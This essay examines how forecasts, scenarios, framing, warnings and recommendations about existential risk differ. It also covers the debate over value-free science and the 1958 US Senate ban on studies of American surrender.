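# Neutral Description and Advocacy in Writing about Existential Risk

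## Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and recommendations

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that took shape in the early 2000s. Its researchers study human extinction and disasters on a comparable scale, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique from inside the field, lists the field's aims: to identify the risks, map their causes, understand the ethics of such calamities and devise ways to prevent them. These aims range from description to proposals for action, and a single paper can cover them all. Readers therefore often disagree about whether a text describes a danger or is advocacy, which is communication intended to bring an audience to a particular view or action.

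### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe is an event that does very severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted existential risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover. His endurable risks would include a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years. He added that an endurable disaster can still be horrible and unacceptable. Some researchers set a numerical threshold for a global catastrophe, such as the death of 10% of the world's population, and most definitions include the Black Death.

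American law defines the terms differently. Under a 2022 act, Title 6 of the U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm human civilization or set it back worldwide. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but the law would class it only as a global catastrophe. Such differences cause errors. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and, as Cremer and Kemp point out, journalists keep reporting his figure as the chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes permanent dystopias and collapses from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of extinction alone has to be smaller.

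Even extinction, which seems easy to define, needs some care. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so the worry must be about early extinction. And if our descendants evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing bad would have happened. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. A forecaster has to settle such points before giving a probability, since otherwise readers can't tell which event it refers to.

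### Five acts and how each can fail

Philosophers of language call predictions, requests, warnings and promises "speech acts", meaning things people do by uttering words. The words alone may not show which act someone has performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of telling someone they will be more punctual in future, which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

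In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle sorts speech acts partly by what he calls direction of fit, which he illustrates with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. The two lists should end up identical. If both lists have bacon but the man took pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper can't, because his mistake was in what he bought. Forecasts are like the detective's list because they have to match the world, while recommendations are like the shopper's list because the world, or at least the shopper, has to match them.

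A forecast is a claim about how likely something is to happen. One way forecasters can fail is by being miscalibrated, as when the events they give a 5% chance happen much more or less often than one time in twenty. Murphy's (1993) essay on weather forecasting, *What is a good forecast?*, says a forecast can be good in three ways. It can match what the forecaster believes, match what then happens, and benefit the people who use it to make decisions. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against events every day, but someone who forecasts a catastrophe this century gets one trial. If no catastrophe occurs, the outcome only slightly favours a rival who said 1% over a forecaster who said 5%, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04. Readers therefore have to rely on the forecaster's reasoning and on any record with shorter-term questions. How much evidence to demand before publishing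 such a number is also partly a moral question, because accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one can do harm, a problem known as inductive risk.

A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, likely or not. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario is therefore flawed if it contradicts itself, for example if world trade collapses on page 3 but the factories on page 10 run on imported parts. If a coherent scenario doesn't come true, the author has not made a mistake, provided that the author never presented it as likely. Many readers nonetheless treated *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about very fast progress in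 AI, as a forecast or a plea.

Framing is a choice of wording, order or emphasis that can change a reader's response while the stated facts stay the same. Unlike the other four acts, it can't be avoided, because anyone who forecasts or warns has to choose some wording. In the standard laboratory example, people rate a medical treatment more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive for five years than when they read that 15% die within five years. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues accept that the two sentences are logically equivalent but deny that readers are irrational to respond to them differently, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other and a listener can learn something from the choice. Sher and McKenzie argued earlier, in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006),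 that people tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased relative to a reference point, and that favourable or unfavourable wording works as an implicit recommendation. On this account, a frame fails when readers draw a false conclusion from it, for instance that a risk has recently grown when it hasn't.

A warning tells people about a harm that they have reason to avoid. Product labels show the full form. In *Speech act theory in support of idealized warning models*, Carstens lists the parts of the ideal warning: a signal word suited to the level of hazard, a statement of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring the warning, and an instruction for avoiding the danger. Everyday warnings are often shorter. One can warn drivers *that* a bridge is weak, which is a description, or warn them *to* keep off it, which is a directive. A warning fails if it concerns a danger that is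 not real, reaches people too late, or leaves them with no idea what to do. It does not fail merely because the harm never comes. If every driver heeds the sign and nobody dies, the warning has worked, whereas an unqualified forecast that the bridge would kill someone has turned out wrong. Such a forecast is self-defeating because publishing it made the event less likely.

A recommendation is a statement that someone should take a particular action. It fails if the action is unwise, either because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits or because a better option was available. Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a statement is a recommendation. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, observes that a gardener can advise a beginner with an imperative ("Water your seedlings after you plant them!") or by stating the fact that watering helps seedlings to root. An author who deletes every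 "should" from a manuscript may therefore still be giving advice. Habgood-Coote also holds, following the philosopher David Gauthier, that the decision remains with the person who receives the advice. An adviser who tries to make the decision and impose it is no longer advising.

### One estimate in five versions

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a severe engineered pandemic this century at 5%. This figure and everything in the table are invented.

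| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare forecast | An engineered pandemic kills at least a tenth of the world's population before 2101. Yes: 5%. No: 95%. |
| Scenario | In 2058 a virus that scientists have altered for a vaccine study infects a laboratory technician. It spreads for three weeks before any hospital recognises it. A vaccine arrives after eleven months, and by then a tenth of humanity is dead. |
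| Loss frame | There is a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity or more this century. |
| Survival frame | There is a 95% chance that humanity will get through this century without losing a tenth of its people to an engineered pandemic. |
| Recommendation | The chance of such a pandemic is 5%, so governments should license every laboratory that alters dangerous viruses. |

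The bare forecast, the loss frame and the survival frame assert the same thing, since an event with a probability of 0.05 has a 0.95 probability of not happening. The forecast states both probabilities, the loss frame only the first, and the survival frame only the second. If Sher and McKenzie are right, readers of the loss frame will tend to infer that the writer finds 5% alarmingly high, while readers of the survival frame will tend to infer that things are safer than one might have feared.

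Rewording can also change the claim without anyone noticing. Restating this estimate as "Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century" changes its meaning, because most people would survive the pandemic in question and other disasters could still kill everyone. Putting the risk at about 1 in 1,400 a year also slightly changes the claim. That figure adds up to 5% over the 74 years left in the century only if the risk stays constant, which the forecaster never said.

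The scenario adds a cause, a date and an order of events, but no probability. Anyone who reads it as a forecast should give it far less than 5%, because it is only one of many ways such a pandemic could happen. If laboratory accidents made up half of the total risk, and the 2050s made up an eighth of that half, the chance of a pandemic from an accident in that decade would be about 0.3%. The details about the technician and the eleven months would lower it further. The choice of cause also affects which remedy seems obvious, since a story about an accident draws attention to laboratory licences and one about terrorists would not.

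The recommendation repeats the estimate and then adds several further claims. Suppose that licensing would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. With a world population of about 8 billion, one percentage point of a disaster that kills a tenth of it comes to 8 million expected deaths averted. But licences might also slow vaccine research. If the delay would cost more than 8 million lives over the same period, the recommendation is unwise on that measure, and the 5% estimate remains exactly as good as it was. A critic who disputes the licences has not yet said anything against the forecast. (To turn the same estimate into a warning, the researcher could put "Danger" at the head of the loss frame and tell readers what to do about it, at which point the warning would include a recommendation.)

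### Three senses of "neutral"

Whether the bare forecast is neutral depends on what "neutral" means. It can mean that the author does not intend to persuade, that the text contains no evaluation, or that readers do not all shift their views in the same direction after reading it. A text can be neutral in one sense but not another, and people who argue about neutrality often have different senses in mind.

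A campaigner who puts the loss frame on a billboard outside a parliament on the morning of a vote intends to persuade, even though the sentence contains no evaluative word. The opposite case is at least as common in academic writing. A researcher with no wish to persuade anyone may write "existential catastrophe" and so bring in an evaluation, because Bostrom's later definition of the term refers to humanity's potential for *desirable* development. Greaves finds that, apart from definitions in terms of premature extinction, no existing definition of the term is purely descriptive. Two colleagues suggested to her that a descriptive definition might be useful, possibly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. She is not convinced, and would let the general concept stay evaluative and have scientists analyse particular events separately, in plainer terms. A description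 like "kills at least a tenth of the world's population" would serve.

Whether a text is neutral in the third sense depends on its audience as much as on its wording. Readers who had put the chance of such a pandemic at 20% should lower their estimate when they see a credible figure of 5%, while readers who had never thought about it will mostly raise theirs. The same sentence could thus be neutral in its effect at a conference of worried virologists and far from neutral in a newspaper. A forecaster probably should not want this kind of neutrality anyway. Murphy's third kind of goodness is benefit to people who make decisions, and a forecast that never changed anyone's mind would give them little. Searle separates the point of an act from its effects on hearers, and on his account a statement need not be an attempt to change anyone. An author can therefore sincerely deny intending to persuade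 and still have moved nearly every reader in the same direction.

### Inferring wishes from the subject

Readers rarely know what an author intends, so they guess from what they can see. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested how well people do this with wording. Participants read about journalists who accurately reported that two invented groups had performed equally well on various tests, but who privately believed stereotypes that favoured one group. The sentence "Balurians are just as good as Arigans at cooking" suggests that the writer thinks Arigans are better, because it makes them the standard. Given either the journalist's belief or the wording, participants had to infer the other. In the first experiment they gave the expected answer 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

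Readers may draw the same kind of inference from an author's choice of subject, though the experiment did not test that. Cremer and Kemp do this with Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper about technologies so destructive that only extreme policing and surveillance might contain them. They read it as an argument that such surveillance is needed. In a footnote they concede that some will see only speculation about a hypothetical case, but reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a magazine, on a podcast and in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. This is decent evidence that he wanted people to take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that he wanted governments to build the system.

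Still, authors in this field give readers some grounds for suspicion. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) clarifies the concept of existential risk and also presents reducing such risk as a guide to action, under a rule he calls "maxipok" (maximise the probability of an OK outcome). A reader who met the concept there could reasonably assume that anyone who uses it also accepts the rule.

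The inference does most damage when it determines what research gets done. A foundation that receives a proposal to study life after a nuclear war may wonder whether the applicants think such a war is tolerable, and the US Senate's 1958 fight over "surrender studies" was about a similar suspicion. Congress has since found one way to avoid this problem, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring a report under the 2022 act with expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The experts who supply these estimates did not choose the subject, so it is not evidence of what they want.

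## Whether a description of catastrophe can be free of values

Hardly anyone objects if a forecaster studies severe engineered pandemics because she dreads them. Philosophers disagree about whether her values may also influence her judgement that the evidence supports a 5% chance of one this century, rather than 1% or 20%. According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in that judgement. The ideal has a democratic appeal because voters and their representatives are supposed to decide what a society aims for, and they can't do so properly if the experts' own aims have already shaped the facts they receive.

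### Weber on facts and values

In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber told students that stating facts is different from saying how people should act. A doctor can learn from medical science how to keep a dying patient alive, but not whether that life is worth living. But Weber thought that science also rests on assumptions that the rules of logic and method are valid and that its results are worth knowing, and that the second assumption can't be proved scientifically.

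Weber thought a scientist can offer conditional statements to someone with a practical decision to make: if you want this end, you will need these means and will have to accept these side effects. In the pandemic case, a virologist could say that licensing laboratories would lower the risk and slow down vaccine research. The listener would then have to decide whether the lower risk is worth the slower research.

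Weber also thought that a professor who pressed his politics on students in a lecture was exploiting their silence, because they had to attend for the sake of their careers and couldn't answer back. At a political meeting, he thought a speaker had a duty to take sides. He called letting "the facts speak for themselves" the most unfair way of putting over a political position. By that standard, a lecture that stated no opinions and contained only true sentences would still be unfair if the lecturer had arranged them to lead to one conclusion.

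Some of Weber's colleagues objected that nobody can keep their sympathies out completely. He answered that scholars also make factual mistakes, and this does not release them from the duty to look for the truth. This seems right as a reply to the complaint that scientists are only human, but it does not answer the argument that even a scientist who reasons perfectly would have to make value judgements.

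### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made that argument. He set aside the familiar points that people choose their research problems according to their values and bring their personalities into the laboratory. Defenders of the ideal could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science begins, and that personal bias is a fault to keep as small as possible. His own argument concerns the reasoning itself:

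1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

Rudner observed that we want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He then gave an example from what is now called the study of existential risk. The Manhattan Project's scientists had to accept that exploding the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner said it would be instructive to know how probable they required this to be, why they settled on that figure and not a higher one, and whether they ever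 consciously thought of the problem in this way.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. Suppose that tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should neither accept nor reject the hypothesis, but give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each decide according to what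 is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and don't accept them. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so has already decided that the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He acknowledged weaknesses in his own position. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, it would be hard to put into practice, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but he thought they could not save the idea that scientists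 accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey's answer works better for beliefs than for reports. A person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a statement about her confidence. But if she writes "5%" in a report, she has chosen to publish that number instead of "between 1% and 20%" or nothing, and people may act on it if it is wrong. This matters more for extinction than for a vaccine, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk by testing a sample. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

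### The threshold for a warning

On Jeffrey's view, the people who receive a probability need a rule for turning it into a decision. He used the Bayes criterion, which selects the action with the greatest expected value. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss if the catastrophe arrives without warning, and suppose for simplicity that a warning would prevent the whole loss. Staying silent then has an expected cost of *pL*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Warning is the better choice when

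*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed catastrophe does 99, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/100, or 1%. Only the ratio matters, so harms of 10 and 990 give the same threshold. Now suppose two analysts have read the same studies and agree that the probability of catastrophe is 5%, but one considers false alarms more harmful, perhaps because she expects the public to stop listening after a few.

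| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of a missed catastrophe | 99 | 90 |
| Threshold for warning | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of silence at 5% | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Expected cost of warning at 5% | 0.95 | 9.50 |
| Decision | Warn | Stay silent |

A and B agree about the evidence, though someone who knew only that A had warned and B had not would probably conclude that they disagreed about the virus. Better evidence would lead them to the same decision about warning only if it moved the probability below 1% or above 10%.

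Some disagreements about whether to warn are still factual. If a warning would prevent only a tenth of the loss, *L* drops from 99 to 9.9 for analyst A, and her threshold rises to about 9%. She would then stay silent at 5% too, even though her values had not changed.

The rule also requires a number for *p*, and many statisticians of Jeffrey's time held that nobody could justify one in many cases. The minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, avoids this problem. In the case above, that means warning whenever *L* is greater than *C*, however improbable the catastrophe. Anyone who applied the rule to human extinction would have to warn about practically anything imaginable. Jeffrey thought people who follow the minimax rule treat nature as a malevolent opponent. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had yet explained when.

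### Value judgements inside the estimate

The 5% in the table is an assumption. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) examines how scientists arrive at such numbers, and her findings challenge Jeffrey's division of labour. She takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel. He and Rudner had located this risk of error at the end of an inquiry, but Douglas finds it at every stage, using evidence from studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

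Toxicologists in these studies compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed rats, and have to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference counts as an effect. For a given test, a stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Regulators will impose needless costs on industry if they rely on false positives and leave the public exposed if they rely on false negatives. Larger groups of animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

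In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to American dioxin regulation. Over the next twelve years, other pathologists twice re-examined the study's slides of rat livers, and all three readings gave different tumour counts. In the last reading, requested by the paper industry, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. After that reading, Maine relaxed its rules. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because an expert could recognise the heavily dosed rats from other damage to their livers, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

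Two pathologists reading the same slides will give regulators different risk estimates if one calls every borderline growth harmless and the other calls them all cancerous. The regulators can apply their own values to the estimate, as Jeffrey wanted, but they never see the slides. Estimates of catastrophic risk involve similar choices. Someone who estimates the chance of accidental nuclear war from past false alarms has to decide which incidents came close enough to count. If the records held ten clear cases and ten doubtful ones, including the doubtful ones would double the apparent rate.

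Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgement can't support a hypothesis or count against it. On her account, values affect how much evidence is enough, because they determine how bad each kind of error would be. She also argues that scientists have too much authority to ignore this, since people act on what they say. Excusing them from considering the foreseeable results of their mistakes would exempt them from a responsibility that everyone else has.

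Even so, the pathologists could have left the borderline cases unsettled and reported how many slides were clearly cancerous, how many were doubtful, and what the risk would be if the doubtful slides were counted as cancerous and if they were not.

### Hedged claims

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal along these lines. He accepts that scientists who assert a plain hypothesis on uncertain evidence have to decide which errors they can tolerate. But advisers can instead give a range, set out the results of several models, state what follows from a disputed assumption, or say only that an outcome is possible. A scientist can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the statement that coal burns. Everyone takes such statements for granted when making decisions, so no one needs to weigh the consequences of their being wrong. Betz's proposal also improves on Jeffrey's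 in one respect, since a scientist who can't defend any probability can report her ignorance instead.

Betz's example is the guidance for authors at the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. The guidance, which includes the panel's calibrated language for likelihood, distinguishes six states of knowledge and matches the form of a statement to each, so that authors give a full probability distribution only when they know enough to support one. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies to Betz, arguing that the panel still has to "translate" claims and that the argument from error applies to its work even on a refined version of his defence.

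The pandemic case shows the difficulty. The statement "An engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity this century" is very unlikely to be wrong, because it would be true whether the probability were 50% or one in a million. For the same reason, a health minister with a 1% threshold for action learns almost nothing from it. An estimate of "between 0.01% and 30%" is little more useful to her, because her threshold lies inside the range. To help her, the scientist has to narrow the range, but every narrowing increases the chance that the truth lies outside it. Deciding where to stop involves weighing the harm of misleading her against the harm of telling her nothing, which is a milder and plainly visible form of Rudner's problem.

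Hedging reduces the role of values in weighing evidence and leaves decision-makers some of the choices that scientists would otherwise make for them. It probably can't remove all values from advice meant to be useful. The philosopher Matthew Brown notes that most, though not all, specialists now reject the value-free ideal.

### The values in "existential risk"

Everything so far would apply even to a forecast without evaluative words. Existential risk studies has a further problem because Bostrom's later definition of "existential risk" includes the word "desirable", so nobody can apply it without some view of which futures are good.

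Cremer and Kemp use the term "techno-utopian approach" for the view they attribute to the field's founders. It combines three beliefs: that there is great value in humans becoming something more than human, that more happy lives make the world better without limit, and that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. Bostrom's list of ways an existential catastrophe could occur includes failing to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this standard, if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but made no major technical progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that few people would agree.

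Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This looks more neutral than Bostrom's definition because it does not specify the potential. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out together, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential before knowing what it is. They think this vagueness makes Ord's definition worse than Bostrom's, because readers can at least see Bostrom's values and reject them. They also consider the counter-argument that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many futures that different people think good. The definition hardly matters for risks like these, but it does matter for a permanent halt in technology, or for a worldwide surveillance state set up to prevent disasters,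 which some people would regard as protection and others as the catastrophe.

Under the threshold formula, the probability at which an analyst should warn of extinction can depend heavily on whether she counts future people. Suppose that a false alarm would do as much harm as 10 million deaths. An analyst who counts only the 8 billion people now alive should warn when the probability exceeds about 1 in 800. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth, and an analyst who counts all of them should warn at 1 in a billion. No evidence can distinguish a probability of 1 in a billion from zero for an event of this kind, so the second analyst's decisions would depend almost entirely on her values. Defining existential risk by lost potential encourages analysts to count future people this way, though it does not require them to.

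Cremer and Kemp also find moral assumptions in the field's methods. Researchers separate risks that could end humanity directly from those that only contribute to its end, and they give priority to the direct ones. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody understands societies well enough to make this distinction, so researchers rely on whichever stories about extinction seem most complete to them. Speculative dangers can then outrank better-documented ones such as climate change.

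Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is to divide the subject between philosophers and risk analysts. Philosophers would study whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good, while risk analysts would study what causes global catastrophes and how those could lead to extinction. Analysts would state their assumptions and distinguish risks that threaten nearly everyone's idea of a good future from risks that threaten only some people's. A wider public would help decide which risks are worth taking. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, so they do not ask for it to be entirely free of values.

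The first replies to Cremer and Kemp's paper on an online forum for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of the field, were mixed. Several commenters thought the paper tried to do too much. One accepted its description of the techno-utopian approach but complained that it asserted objections, ignored defenders' existing answers, and didn't mention how hard it would be to give future generations a say in a democratic process. The same critic objected to a passage suggesting that a future without industry need not be abhorrent, and replied that a future in which nearly half of all children die would be abhorrent. A defender answered that such a future would be acceptable under some moral codes and not others, which was the paper's point.

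The complaints about breadth seem fair, and the omission of future generations is a real gap in a case for democracy, but neither refutes the argument about definitions. The critic who finds a world without industry abhorrent may well be right, but that is a moral judgement, and a definition that depends on it is not neutral. Greaves's definition in terms of premature extinction avoids the problem but leaves out permanent dictatorship, which many researchers want to include.

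### Which values neutrality could exclude

Values cannot be removed from the choice of topic. Weber said that scientists must presuppose that their results are worth knowing, Rudner treated the choice of problem as separate from his argument, and Douglas accepts that values may openly decide it. A person who studies nuclear winter because it terrifies her can get the same temperatures from the same model as someone who finds it merely interesting. Distortion arises when many researchers choose the same topic, because a hundred careful papers on one danger and two on another will make the first look larger. Funding can steer researchers toward the same topics. Cremer reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one offered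 to pay for more of it.

Writers can do more about the values in their choice of words. If they mean deaths, they can name a plain event, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Some framing will remain, and the threshold of a tenth still reflects someone's idea of what is bad enough to count. But readers can see the threshold, and those who prefer another can ask for a different estimate.

To stay neutral, researchers can and should avoid using values as evidence. A pandemic isn't more likely because it would be horrifying or because an alarming figure might do good. Values are harder to keep out of judgments about how much evidence is enough, for the reasons Rudner and Douglas gave. A researcher making such a judgment can report the doubtful cases separately and show how the estimate changes when she counts them differently.

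Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that when recommending policy, advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several sets of policies to serve different goals. This is close to Weber's conditional advice and to what later writers call the "honest broker" role. Without disclosing her own values, an adviser could tell a minister that the probability of a pandemic is 5%, and that someone who considers a missed pandemic 99 times as bad as a false alarm should warn the public, while someone who considers it only 9 times as bad should not.

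## The charge that studying a terrible outcome is disloyal

Advisers can't give conditional advice about an outcome nobody has studied, but some outcomes are so unwelcome that people see studying them as a betrayal. In August 1958 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 to stop the government from paying for any study of when the United States should surrender. In 1961 a reviewer in *Scientific American* attacked as immoral a book about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Both uproars concerned analysts at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force. The critics argued in much the same way, although one analyst had written about surrendering and the other about fighting on.

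### The surrender studies of 1958

Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at RAND, had worked part-time for years on how wars end. His book *Strategic Surrender* (1958) is mostly history. Amrine (1958), in a magazine review also titled *Strategic Surrender*, counted 184 of the book's 258 pages on the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Kecskemeti defined surrender as an agreement between winner and loser to skip the last round of fighting. A beaten army can usually still kill some of the winner's soldiers, so the loser has something to trade. After Hitler's death, the German government under Admiral Dönitz kept fighting the Russians while its troops readily surrendered to the British and Americans, and two and a half to three million soldiers and civilians used the delay to escape westwards. Kecskemeti also criticised the Allied demand for unconditional surrender.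 If the winners refuse to deal with any enemy government, there may be nobody on the other side with the authority to surrender.

Kecskemeti devoted only thirteen pages to the future. In them he considered a country that could destroy its opponent's forces in a first strike, and suggested that the opponent might then surrender without fighting. He did not name the United States or the Soviet Union.

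On 8 August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who wrote on military affairs for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three agencies working for the Pentagon were studying whether the country could survive an all-out nuclear attack and fight on. One of them, he wrote, was studying when surrender would be advisable. According to *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment*, a historian's account in American Diplomacy, Senator Stuart Symington put the article into the Congressional Record to show that President Eisenhower was neglecting the country's defences. Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, had presidential ambitions and little interest in surrender itself. Newspapers soon reported that Eisenhower was furious and had pressed the Pentagon hard to find out what had happened.

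Richard Russell, a Democrat from Georgia, told the Senate that he knew of no war in history won by a nation that had entered it with a plan for surrendering. He said that if the administration was considering surrender, the country should give up at once and save the billions it was spending on defence. He did not mind if scholars studied past surrenders as far back as Attila the Hun. But he wanted to assure Americans that their government would not consider surrendering even in theory, so he proposed an amendment to a spending bill that would cut off funding for studies of an American surrender.

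Styles Bridges, a Republican from New Hampshire, wanted the government to dismiss any employee who had taken part in such a study. He called the study "the typical Communist technique of working from within" to brainwash Americans and prepare them for appeasement. An accused researcher would have found this charge hard to answer, because a secret Communist would also deny it.

Facts about the book made little difference. Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, tried and failed to bring the debate back to what Kecskemeti had written. William Knowland, the Republican leader, presented a Defense Department statement that the research was meant mainly to show what might make America's enemies surrender. He also assured Russell that the word "surrender" was not in the President's vocabulary.

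John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, turned the question of loyalty against the amendment. He argued that it either assumed officials were already planning a surrender or implied that they might spend the money that way if the Senate didn't stop them, and that both showed a lack of faith in the government. He also wondered whether the ban would apply to cases like the surrender of Corregidor in 1942 or of Robert E. Lee's army in 1865. Richard Neuberger, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether, if a newspaper reported that the President planned to paint the White House green, the Senate would ban the spending without holding a hearing to find out if the story was true.

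Two other senators said that voting against the amendment would look like a willingness to consider surrender terms, while voting for it would look like an admission that somebody had been studying them. Frank Lausche of Ohio wished that Russell had never offered it, but thought withdrawing it now would do more harm than good, and voted yes. Time magazine called the subject "the year's silliest issue". Since several senators voted for the amendment reluctantly, the 88 votes are poor evidence of how many believed that anyone was contemplating surrender.

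### What the ban covers

Eisenhower signed the amendment into law on 27 August as section 1602 of *Public Law 85-766* (1958). It bars the use of appropriated funds to pay any person or firm to study or plan when, how or under what conditions the government "should surrender this country and its people to any foreign power". A second clause cuts off the salary of any federal employee who proposes or contracts for such studies or plans, "in any event or under any circumstances". The same act also barred the Atomic Energy Commission from giving fellowships to people who advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The ban on surrender studies was still law in April 2026, as 50 U.S.C. § 3328, *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations*.

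Read literally, the law forbids studies of when the United States *should* surrender, which end in a recommendation. It doesn't clearly forbid describing the conditions in which the country *would* have to surrender, and Kecskemeti's history of four foreign surrenders falls outside it. But officials whose salaries were at stake were unlikely to rely on such a fine distinction, particularly after Bridges had threatened their jobs. The law also applies to secret work, but not to privately funded work.

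### Whether a surrender study existed

The sources disagree about whether anyone had studied an American surrender. The White House said that no public money had been spent on studying how or when the United States might surrender, and *American Diplomacy* also concludes that the government sponsored no such study. In October 1958 the editors of *Air Force* magazine said the same in a note above Amrine's review, but a month later they retracted it and printed a reply from Phillips.

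In *More About Strategic Surrender*, Phillips explained that he had meant three separate projects. One was Kecskemeti's book. Another was a civil defence study for the Army, which estimated that between 15 million and 90 million Americans would die, depending on the attack and the defences. The third belonged to an agency he still didn't name. He identified this project as the general study of all-out war that a deputy assistant secretary of defense had described to senators in August. That study included the conditions that might force either the Soviet Union or the United States to surrender.

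Phillips had a reason to defend his story. But the official's explanation had appeared in the press before the vote, and the Pentagon had no obvious motive to invent a detail that would embarrass it. Probably part of a larger study dealt with what might force the country to surrender, and nobody was planning how to surrender. The White House denial can then be true in a narrow sense, if "study" means a project devoted to surrender.

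Phillips did not advocate surrender either. He mentioned it to show readers what he thought inadequate military spending could lead to, and he later complained that Congress had legislated against studying the danger when it should have prepared for it.

### Kahn's postwar states

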